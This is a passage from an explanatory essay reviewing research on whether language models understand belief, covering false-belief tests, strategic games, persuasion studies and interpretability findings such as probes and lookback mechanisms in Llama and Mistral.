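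Rivière and colleagues also checked whether the models could keep track of what had happened, which they call situation modelling. Olmo2 13B learned to say where the object was at the start and at the end before it learned to predict where David would look, and it remained better at tracking the object. We would expect this order if the ability to follow beliefs builds on the ability to follow events. But the model could name only the person who moved the object, not the person who had originally put it away. And when the last sentence was about what Marta thinks, the model tended to say the wine was in the garage, even though Marta had moved it from there. Ullman found the same mistake about Mark and the cat in 2023.

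Rivière and colleagues suggest that Olmo2 13B may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to reason about belief. Their evidence fits that description well. A person who understood belief and knew that Marta had moved the wine would not think she expected to find it in the garage.

Kosinski, Ullman, and Strachan and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, and Rivière and colleagues tested small open models, so their error rates do not describe the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Ullman expected later models to pass his tests, and models that can solve unfamiliar puzzles and long mathematical problems probably do. But his test stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. He apologised in a footnote for making future tests harder by publishing them. Hu and colleagues add that companies can train their models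 on the questions that researchers send them.

A convincing test of a current model would need altered stories that nobody has published, matching versions in which the character's belief is true, and a comparison group of people who read the same stories. It would also need some stories with plots quite unlike Sally's, so that the model can't tell from the plot that it is being tested on false belief.

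### What a pass shows in each sense of understanding

A model that passed such a test would have a functional understanding of belief, at least in short written stories. GPT-4's results in 2023 supported the weaker claim that it could usually tell true beliefs from false ones in stories with familiar plots. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model can use what it knows about someone's belief when it has to act. That ability is also part of functional understanding, and it needs different tests.

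Right answers are only indirect evidence of representational understanding. They are stronger evidence when the model has to track several people's beliefs separately, because shortcuts based on the plot no longer work. Olmo2 13B's mistakes about Marta suggest that it had no single, coherent record of who knew what.

Whether passing a false-belief test is evidence of semantic understanding depends on one's theory of meaning. If a word's meaning is its role in inference, a good score on the altered stories is evidence of understanding, because they test how "believes" connects with seeing, being told and acting. On Floridi's account, a good score is not evidence of understanding.

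A pass gives us almost no evidence about experiential understanding, even when the model can also explain why a remark like Lisa's would hurt, as GPT-4 sometimes did.

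## Can models act on what others believe?

Someone who knows that Sally expects to find her marble in the basket can tell her it is now in the box, or keep quiet if Anne is planning a surprise. A system that had only learned how people talk about minds might state Sally's belief correctly but then behave as if she already knew the marble had been moved.

Explicit theory of mind is the ability to say what someone believes. Applied theory of mind is the ability to use that knowledge to predict, judge or choose an action. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) cites clinical research on people who correctly identify what others believe but don't use that knowledge when predicting what others will do.

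Riemer and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction, between literal and functional theory of mind, in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues explain in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) that literal theory of mind is the ability to track or predict other people's mental states and behaviour, while functional theory of mind is the ability to turn correct inferences about them into sensible decisions. According to Saxena and colleagues, a model that says Sally will look in the basket has applied its knowledge of her belief, but under Riemer and colleagues' distinction it has shown only literal theory of mind, because it has not had to decide anything itself.

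### Naming a belief and predicting what follows

Gu and colleagues built a test called SimpleToM to measure explicit and applied theory of mind on the same stories. Each two-sentence story describes someone who lacks a piece of information. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to use common sense to work out what the character doesn't know. For example, a story might say that the yoghurt in a sealed pot has gone mouldy, and that Maya takes the pot off the shelf and walks to the till. The model then answers three questions, each with two possible answers: whether Maya knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the yoghurt or report it, and whether paying for it would be reasonable.

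Saxena and colleagues gave SimpleToM to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. It identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time, but it predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged that behaviour correctly only 26.2% of the time. The three scores average 51.5%, which looks like guessing and hides the gap between the first score and the other two.

Llama scored 28.9% on the behaviour questions, where guessing would have given 50%, most likely because it often predicted what Maya would do if she knew what the reader knows. Saxena and colleagues list this among the recurring errors they found, and Olmo2 13B made the same kind of mistake about David's wine. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judged behaviour correctly only 3.1% of the time. It may have blamed people for things they couldn't have known, or it may have given one kind of answer whatever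 the story said, as LLaMA2-70B apparently did in the faux pas test.

The gap is much smaller or reversed on other tests. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, the three models that Saxena and colleagues tested did at most 8.5 percentage points better on explicit questions than applied ones. On DynToM, which follows mental states as they change over time, Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. The gap on SimpleToM therefore doesn't hold for small models in general, and may depend on how its stories hide the relevant information.

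### Missing capacity or unused competence

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. The models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a prediction, or they may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it under ordinary conditions. The researchers investigated by giving the models several kinds of help and measuring how much their scores improved.

Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. This is evidence of unused competence, because Llama could already identify the mental state almost every time without the reminder. But the reminder also indicated that Maya's ignorance was relevant to the question. Noticing this without help is a large part of applied theory of mind, so the reminder may have supplied the step that the model couldn't do itself. The new score is also only 13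 points better than guessing, which is low if the model needed only a prompt.

Other kinds of help are even harder to interpret. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama an answered question about a related story, it predicted behaviour correctly 66.0% of the time, but its score for judging behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The example therefore didn't teach it a general ability to apply beliefs. The answered examples could also contain facts that helped with the new question. In another experiment, they briefly trained a small set of extra weights on the answered questions before each test. This training can teach a model something new, so an improvement doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge.

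A lack of improvement after extra training also doesn't show that the capacity is missing. Qwen's score on OpenToM stayed at exactly 40.5% after the training, but putting the same answered questions in the prompt instead raised it to 60.4%.

The best evidence for a missing capacity comes from DynToM. Saxena and colleagues gave the models tables listing the characters' mental states at each stage, so the models didn't have to infer them. Llama's overall score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen's from 35.7% to 42.2%. The tables were little help to models that couldn't reason about how one state leads to another. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because Llama reached 32.6% when it saw answered examples instead of the tables.

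All these models are small, with 7 to 20 billion weights. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in models with more than 70 billion weights or in the leading commercial ones. Tests in which a model has to make its own decisions, including games, give some evidence about larger models.

### Games against an opponent who learns

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play two games that reward players for anticipating an opponent. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Shirking pays better than working if the employer doesn't inspect, and worse if he does. If p is the employee's estimate of the probability that he won't inspect, the advantage of working over shirking is

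50 − 100p,

so she should work if p is below 0.5 and shirk if it is above.

Players can use different depths of reasoning to estimate what the employer will do. Suppose the employee estimated p at 0.4, shirked anyway and was not caught.

- At level 0 she learns only from her own rewards. Shirking has just paid off, so she is more inclined to shirk again.
- At level 1 she learns from what the employer does. He didn't inspect, so she moves p part of the way towards 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, p becomes 0.4 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.58. The advantage of working is 50 − 58 = −8, so she shirks.
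- At level 2 she also remembers that the employer is learning from her. If he had expected her to work with probability 0.4, seeing her shirk will make him more likely to inspect. With a weight of 0.25 on this correction, p becomes 0.58 + 0.25 × (0 − 0.4) = 0.48. The advantage of working is now 2, so she works.

Each participant played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that reasoned at level 2. Sohail and colleagues told the human participants they were playing a real person. Some models only chose between working and shirking, while others first had to predict what the employer would do. The table gives the average payoff per round, with the human figure converted to the same scale, and the level of reasoning that best fits the choices.

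| Player | Payoff | Best-fitting level | Payoff when predicting first | Best-fitting level when predicting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | None | 22.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 0 | 25.1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 0 | 27.8 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| People | 27.3 | 2 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as people when it made a prediction first, and GPT-5 did so without having to make one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to reason before it answers, so it may have been making predictions anyway.

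The other three models earned much more with the extra instruction, but their predictions don't support the idea that it brought out an unused ability to predict the employer. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Part of the reason they earned more may be that they became harder to predict. A player who mixes her choices can do quite well in this game without any idea of what the employer is thinking. Without the instruction, DeepSeek almost always made the same choice, working in only 1.4% of rounds, which is a bad way to play against an employer who learns. With the instruction, it worked in about 40%.

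### One level above the opponent

The second game, rock-paper-scissors, tests whether a player can adjust to opponents who reason at different levels. Suppose both players have mostly played rock so far. A level-0 player keeps playing rock, and a player at any higher level expects her opponent to reason one level below her. The table shows what each would play and how she would do.

| Level | Expects | Plays | Against level 0 (rock) | Against level 1 (paper) | Against level 2 (scissors) |
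|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Rock | Draw | Loss | Win |
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Win | Draw | Loss |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | Loss | Win | Draw |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Draw | Loss | Win |

The best player here reasons exactly one level above her opponent, and reasoning too far ahead can be as bad as not reasoning far enough. A level 2 player loses to someone who always plays rock, because she expects paper and plays scissors.

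Sohail and colleagues had people play 40 rounds against a program at each of levels 0, 1 and 2, while each run of a model faced only one of the three. They relabelled the three moves J, Q and Z for the models, because models favour some of the usual words. GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against every opponent. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the average score per round fell by about 0.03 for people and 0.23 for DeepSeek with each extra level of the opponent's reasoning, but rose by about 0.06 for GPT-5. Sohail and colleagues also estimated how deeply each player was reasoning. They found that GPT-5 tended to settle one level above its opponent in all three cases, while people did this reliably only against the simplest opponent.

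Asking DeepSeek to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own did not significantly change its overall score, though it did less badly against deeper reasoners. The same instruction helped a lot in the inspection game, so it does not reliably help across games.

GPT-5 also had advantages over the human players. Its prompt included a record of the last ten rounds and it had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that only GPT-5 had a record. The comparison shows that GPT-5 can play these games very well, but people might have played better with a notepad and more time.

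### What fitted choices reveal about process

Sohail and colleagues wrote down several formulas for how a player might choose, adjusted each formula's settings to match the recorded choices, and compared how well the formulas predicted those choices. They inferred level-2 reasoning from this comparison and never observed it directly. GPT-4.1 went from a pattern that fits a player who ignores the employer to one that fits a player who anticipates his reactions, a change that the payoffs alone couldn't have shown.

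But the winning formula is only the best of those on the list. A model might compute something else that leads to similar choices, and the last table shows how easily this happens. Players at levels 0 and 3 both play rock and beat the level-2 opponent, although the level-0 player has not thought about her opponent at all. A longer record of play would usually distinguish the two, because their choices would diverge, but it could not rule out a formula that nobody had tested.

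One check is to simulate the game with the fitted formula and compare the results with the player's behavior. For people in the inspection game, the level-2 formula reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. For GPT-5, it reproduced how often the model worked and how much it earned, but not how often it switched. GPT-5 changed its choice in 53% of rounds, compared with 43% in the simulation. The formula therefore doesn't capture everything GPT-5 was doing. Sohail and colleagues say that their method cannot reveal the mechanism inside the models.

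### Good play without a good model of the opponent

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, examine the process more directly by using opponents whose beliefs they can look up. The game is repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a point if both players choose the same place, and otherwise the hider does. The opponent is a program whose belief is a numerical estimate of what the model will do next, so the researchers can compare the model's statements about the opponent with that estimate and with the program's planned move.

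A player can win this game with a poor estimate, because the move depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 0.5. If the hider will go left with probability 0.55, a seeker who puts the probability at 0.95 makes the same choice as one who knows the true figure.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on records of good moves. As a seeker against a level-2 opponent, it went from losing 13.5 points per match to gaining 2.3. Another version, trained to write down a strategy and a prediction before each move, also played better than before. But when the researchers asked it what the opponent believed, its answers were less accurate than if it had always said 50%.

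GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, had a similar weakness. Its reports of the opponent's belief were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while a constant answer of 50% would have been off by about 11. The constant answer is hard to beat because the opponent seldom had a confident belief. Still, the reports gave GPT-5.4 no useful information about its opponent. When Xie and colleagues supplied the opponent's true belief instead, GPT-5.4 chose the best action on 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36. When they supplied shuffled beliefs, which belonged to other decisions, it chose worse than it had with its own reports. This suggests that the content of the true belief helped, not just having a number to work with.

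GPT-5.4 used beliefs very well but couldn't identify them. Saxena and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Llama, which identified beliefs almost perfectly but couldn't use them. The models' difference in size may partly explain this, but the tasks also differ in which step is hard. In SimpleToM, two sentences are enough to show what Maya doesn't know, and the hard part is taking that into account. In hide-and-seek, the model has to infer a belief from a long list of moves, but it can then use a simple rule to choose a place. Xie and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 might have been following such a rule. A single score on an applied test therefore doesn't show whether the difficulty lies in inferring a belief or in applying it.

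Xie and colleagues also found that asking a model for a prediction first can lower its score. When GPT-5.4 had to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing, it gained nine points per match as a hider, but its gain as a seeker was too small to distinguish from chance. The same requirement lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by more than 25 points per match in both roles against an opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones, which can happen when a model acts on wrong predictions.

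### Arranging what someone will believe

Games reward a player for predicting what others will do, but people also use their understanding of belief to change what others think. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this by reversing the false-belief task. The model has to give a character a false belief, rather than read about one and answer a question. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it can't tell them anything. To make Sally wrongly believe that her marble is in the basket, it could bring her into the room, put the marble in the basket while she is there, send her out and then move the marble to the box.

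The tasks get harder when the model has to bring about several beliefs at once, or beliefs about beliefs, such as making Anne wrongly think that Sally knows where the marble is. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story, which makes it possible to compare how well a model answers questions with how well it acts. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks involving a false belief, with percentages calculated from the counts that Slater and colleagues report.

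| Model | Answered all the questions | Produced the beliefs by acting | Success in acting where it had answered correctly | Success in acting where it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |

Three of these models show a large gap between explicit and applied theory of mind, so the gap is not confined to small models. GPT-5 did worst on the questions but was by far the best at acting. It succeeded at 73% of the tasks whose questions it had got wrong. Either it can use information about beliefs that it can't reliably report, or it made careless mistakes in answering. Slater and colleagues suggest that tasks in this form may have been easier for GPT-5 because companies train models to act as agents.

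Some of the other models' failures have causes other than a poor grasp of belief. To succeed by acting, a model must achieve every goal at once, so it can correctly predict what Sally would conclude from each event and still fail because it loses track of which room she is in. Slater and colleagues' comparison shows that acting is harder for most models, but it doesn't separate difficulty with planning from difficulty with using beliefs.

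Forty people did the same tasks by dragging characters and objects around a screen, and GPT-5 was the only model that beat them. The researchers also changed the setting of the tasks, for example from a hotel to a military base, while keeping the logic identical. People's results hardly changed, but GPT-5's varied more, which suggests that it partly relied on associations with the setting. The characters were also unusually easy to manage, because they went wherever the model sent them without questioning the reason.

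### Agreeing without talking

A player who wants to cooperate has to predict what the other player will choose. Rocca and colleagues gave two copies of the same model a list of four words and asked them to pick the same one without communicating. In one game, the copies played a tailor and a surgeon, and the words were "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

If each knows the other's profession, they should both choose "stitches", which relates to both jobs. If the tailor knows that her partner is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about her, he has no reason to choose "stitches". The tailor should then choose "scalpel", and so should the surgeon, who knows that his partner knows his job. If neither knows anything about the other, Rocca and colleagues think both should choose "bicycle", the only word related to neither profession.

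Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game of the first two kinds. It had trouble with the third kind unless it was instructed to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other thirteen models, which were smaller, succeeded in only about 20–30% of the games in which one player knew more than the other. The most common mistake was for the tailor to choose "fabric" or "stitches", as though the surgeon knew who she was. In other games, the models correctly described what both players knew but still failed to agree on a word, again showing explicit but not applied theory of mind.

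The results for the third kind of game are less convincing because the list reveals some information the players are not supposed to have. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" might reasonably guess that her partner is a surgeon and choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues had no human players, so nobody knows how many people would pick "bicycle". Copies of one model may also match because they share the same habits, without considering each other's knowledge. Pairing different models, as Rocca and colleagues plan to do, would make such matches less likely.

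### Does persuasion require a model of the listener?

The most striking evidence that models can influence people comes from outside these games. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people sometimes say they agree just to be polite, but are less likely to give money for that reason.

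Persuading people well seems to require understanding them. A canvasser who notices that a man distrusts large charities will talk about how her charity spends its money rather than how many countries it works in. She is applying theory of mind, because she uses a belief she has attributed to him to decide what to say.

Persuasion doesn't always require keeping track of what the other person believes. A printed appeal can raise a lot of money even though every reader gets the same text and nothing in it represents any reader's beliefs. A language model is trained on many arguments and appeals, along with people's replies to them. It might have learned which reasons persuade most people and how to put them clearly. It could also have learned which answer usually follows which objection, without keeping track of what the person it is talking to believes. Floridi could then count its success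 at persuasion as another case of effective action without understanding.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving some people replies that the model wrote for somebody with different doubts, much as Xie and colleagues supplied beliefs from the wrong point in a game. These replies would have to be as long and well written as the originals and make sense in the new conversation. If they persuaded people just as well, the model's advantage would come from its general stock of arguments. If they were much less persuasive, the model must have been using information about each listener.

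Even then, the information might be fairly superficial. A model can answer someone who says that charities waste money by responding only to the words he typed. A harder case is a man who says he can't afford to donate but actually suspects fraud. If a model worked this out from his questions and offered him a way to check that the charity was genuine, it would be acting on a belief he had never stated.

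## What do the internal workings of models show?

Block and Searle argued that right answers are not enough, because it matters how a system produces them. Both sides of the dispute therefore have a reason to look inside language models.

Engineers built language models, but they don't know in advance what procedures the models will use. Keller and Eisenmann explain this with three levels of description that David Marr proposed in 1982 for studying the brain: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers chose the problem when they chose what to train the model on, and they know the physical parts and every multiplication the software performs. But an automatic process set the billions of weights, so nobody knows in advance what procedure those multiplications carry out together when a model answers a question about Sally.

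### Probes and causal interventions

At each layer, a network has a list of numbers for every token in the text. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes one such list, x, and computes

w · x + b.

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, so that the result is positive when the text has a certain feature and negative when it doesn't. For example, if w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, activity of (1, 0.4) gives 2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1, and activity of (0.2, 0.6) gives 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.7. In real models, the activity is a list of thousands of numbers. If the probe also works on new texts, the activity contains information about the feature.

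A probe, which is a classifier trained on a network's internal activations, can find information that the network doesn't use. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. A classifier could still find jet streams in the model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands them. A probe can also detect the wrong feature. If only the texts about politicians mention people, a probe for politicians may be detecting people instead.

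Causal interventions test whether the network uses the information. Researchers can add a direction such as w to the list of numbers, which pushes the network towards the state that the probe classifies as "present". They can also copy in activity from a run on a different text, or switch off part of the network. If the output changes as their hypothesis predicts, and a random change has little effect, the network was probably using the information.

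### The Othello experiments

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made these methods well known with *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from games of Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own turns them over, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what colour each disc is now. Othello-GPT reliably predicted legal moves, even in games with an opening the researchers had left out of its training data. Their best probes read the state of the squares from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered the activity so that the probe's reading changed for one square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

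Those probes were small networks, and linear probes had failed, so a sceptic could suspect that the model had no clear record of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes succeed when trained to label pieces "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the model's activity changed its predicted moves.

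*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the reconstructed board applies only to the game the researchers trained the network on, and leaves out the process that generates the moves. Both points are fair, and Othello is much simpler than social life, with 64 squares and no hidden information. Still, the experiments show that a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can build an internal model of something that isn't stated in the sequence, just as Sally's beliefs may not be stated in a story about her.

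### What Noor believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of beliefs in Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about what was in the pitcher, then trained probes to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

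| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The probes read the activity of attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer. Many heads had information about whether the statement was true. Most had none about whether Noor believed it, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers were right about this more than 80% of the time.

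A linear probe score above 80% suggests that the network had already combined what happened with what Noor saw. If a head instead recorded separately whether the statement was true and whether Noor saw the swap, the probe could only add up evidence from the two records. It could then get at most three of the table's four rows right, or 75% if the rows are equally common.

Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activity of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions about what characters believe. They did the same with a small model from DeepSeek. The last column of the table gives the share of stories where a model answered both versions correctly.

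| Model and direction of the push | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no push | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, "this is not true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, "the character believes this, and it is not true" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no push | 73% | 47% | 37% |
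| DeepSeek, "the character believes this, and it is not true" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Without a push to its internal activity, Mistral usually answered as though the character knew everything the reader knew. Pushing the activity along the combined direction nearly doubled the share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right, while pushing it along a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that Mistral's answers depend on the activity the probes found.

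DeepSeek's rise from 47% to 74% is weaker evidence than it looks, because its score fell when the character had seen the change, and its score for both versions together hardly moved. The push may have made it more willing to say that characters are wrong, which is one of the shortcuts Kosinski used true-belief stories to catch.

Zhu and colleagues found the combined direction using questions about belief, but it also affected Mistral's answers to other kinds of question. When they applied it while Mistral predicted what characters would do, Mistral's score for characters who had missed the change rose from 30% to 40%. When Mistral had to work backwards from an action to a belief, its score for these characters rose from 22% to 38%, but its score for characters who had seen the change fell from 91% to 73%. So the activity is not tied to one form of question, but changing it can improve some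 answers about belief while making others worse.

Zhu and colleagues describe the record of whether the statement is true as the model's own belief, which goes further than the evidence supports. A network that tracks what is in Noor's pitcher has a record of a fact in the story, but a novelist's notebook can contain the same record and has no beliefs.

### How a model keeps track of Bob and Carla

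The probes show that some heads carry information about belief, but not how the network arrives at it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to work out the whole procedure, mainly in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used very short stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither person sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes is in the cup.

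According to Prakash and colleagues, the network answers in five steps.

1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. They call these marks ordering IDs. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup beside the mark for the coffee. This binds the three together. It does the same for Bob, the bottle and the beer at the word "beer".
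3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network copies their marks to the last token of the prompt, where it will produce the answer.
4. Attention at the last token finds the place in the story where the same two marks are stored, and brings back the mark for "second drink". It does not yet bring back the word "coffee".
5. Attention then finds the drink that has this mark and brings back the word itself.

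Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. It resembles a common programming technique in which a program stores the address of a piece of data and fetches the data only when required. This is useful to a network that reads a story before the question. The network seems to store who did what and work out the belief when it reaches the question, so it may not keep a finished list of what each person believes.

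The researchers tested the steps by copying the activity at the last token, one layer at a time, from the model's run on a second story into its run on the original story. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob then fills his bottle with a different drink. The right answer to the same question is now "tea".

If the network had already retrieved the word, copying its activity should change the answer to the original story from "coffee" to "tea". This happened in all 80 test cases when the researchers copied activity from layers after the 56th. If the network had retrieved only the mark for "first drink", the answer should instead be "beer", the first drink in the original story. The model did answer "beer" when they copied activity from layers 34 to 52. Beer was not the right answer in either run, so this result is strong evidence for two-stage retrieval.

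The table gives the main results for the answer "coffee".

| Where the researchers replaced activity | Layers | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| The people and containers, with activity at the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | Beer |
| The two drinks | 33–38 | Beer |
| The last token | 34–52 | Beer |
| The last token | After 56 | Tea |

In the test on the two drinks, the second story had the same two sentences in reverse order. The researchers replaced the activity at "beer" with the activity at the same word in the other story, where it came second, and did the same for "coffee". The words stayed the same and only their marks changed, but the model now answered "beer".

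These results rule out the idea that the model had stored the answers. The researchers built the stories from lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, and the procedure uses the order of these items, whatever they are. Block would count that as a general method, but it isn't yet specific to tracking beliefs, because a model could answer "What is in Carla's cup?" in the same way. The story also contains no false beliefs. Bob doesn't know what is in the cup, so the correct answer about his belief is "unknown".

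### When Bob can see Carla

The second set of stories adds a sentence about who can see whom, so belief matters more. If Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should believe the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the network forms another mark, a visibility ID, at this sentence and copies it to the tokens that follow. A third lookback matches the two copies and brings back information about Carla, so the model can use what she did to answer a question about Bob.

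To test this, the researchers gave the model a story in which Bob could not see Carla, and copied in the model's internal activity from a story in which he could. They checked whether its answer changed from "unknown" to the drink in the cup.

| Where they replaced activity | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Only the sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| Only the question and the tokens after it | After 31 |
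| Both | From 10 onwards |

From layer 24 to layer 31, neither replacement worked alone, but the two together did. The lookback hypothesis explains why. The network has already made two copies of the mark by then, and replacing only one leaves them mismatched. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what the lookback retrieves. It may be Carla's ordering ID, but a story with only two people isn't enough to tell.

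The model had a good deal of help. The prompt told it that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, and that it should answer "unknown" if a character had no belief. Each story also stated who could see whom. The model didn't have to work out that Bob could see through a window, or that seeing leads to knowing, an inference that models missed in Ullman's story about the transparent bag.

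Prakash and colleagues tested fifteen models and looked for the mechanism only in the three that answered more than 80% of the questions correctly in both sets of stories. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 95% right when neither character could see the other and 92% when the story said who could see whom. A smaller Llama model with 8 billion weights got 35% and 9%. An instruction-trained version of Olmo2 13B, the model whose development Rivière and colleagues followed, got 52% and 36%. The lookbacks therefore show how some capable models answer these questions, and other models may do something different.

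Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their tests on the collection of stories that includes Noor's, where characters do have false beliefs. The last token carried the mark for the answer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59, which is close to the earlier results. They call this evidence preliminary because it is hard to change one detail at a time in these stories without making them incoherent.

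### Three tiers of understanding

Even if the lookbacks are real and fairly general, whether they amount to understanding depends on what a mechanism has to do to count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz, who later proposed "sound circuitry", take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they divide understanding into three tiers.

Understanding a concept involves connecting different appearances of the same thing. Researchers found a feature (a direction in the model's internal activity) in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

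State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and can update them. Othello-GPT's record of the board is Beckmann and Queloz's main example.

Principled understanding replaces separate facts with a rule that covers them all. One example is a small network that learned modular addition on a circle with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 13. Researchers found that its general method was to convert each number to an angle and add the angles. Moving 55 steps and then 71 more makes 126 steps, which is once around the circle plus 13.

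The findings about Noor and Bob fit best in the second tier. Both networks seem to combine facts that vary from story to story, such as who acted and who was watching, and their answers depend on the result. The lookbacks also give some support for the third tier, since they work for any names and drinks. But Beckmann and Queloz describe a simpler circuit that continues repeated sequences, so that "Michael" leads to "Jordan" if "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in the text. It too works for any words, but they say it falls short of principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts. Binding Carla to her coffee has the same limitation.

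The visibility lookback comes closer to a principle, because it connects seeing with believing in every story. But the prompt stated that principle, so the network may only have been following an instruction. Researchers could test this by removing the instruction and describing what Bob can see without using words like "observe". If the same mechanism appeared, the network would have learned the connection in training.

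### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz also provide the best material for a sceptic. They conclude that a language model is a "motley mix of mechanisms", some sophisticated and some crude, which mostly work in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one pathway that estimates the sum at about 92 and others that work out its last digit. Together they produce 95. Even Othello-GPT has rules that apply only to particular squares, and in the last few moves of a game it seems to rely less on its record of the board.

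Crude mechanisms can also override more sophisticated ones. Researchers found a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's subject matter can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if the premises are absurd.

The same thing could happen with belief. A model might have the lookback mechanism and still say that Sam expects chocolate in a transparent bag, because it has learned from hundreds of similar stories that the label fools the character. Prakash and colleagues ran their interventions only on stories that the model answered correctly, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens. Studying the failures would be at least as informative. It could show whether the model represents the character's belief correctly in the middle layers and then loses it, which would be a failure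 of performance, or never represents it correctly, which would mean that the model lacks the competence for that kind of story.

People use crude shortcuts too, so finding shortcuts mixed with other mechanisms in a model doesn't show that it understands nothing. Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many cases. They saw little sign of central control in language models. They also cited the models' poor performance on ARC puzzles as evidence of difficulty discovering new principles after training, but the high ARC scores of 2026 have made that evidence out of date.

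### Words that a model is ready to say

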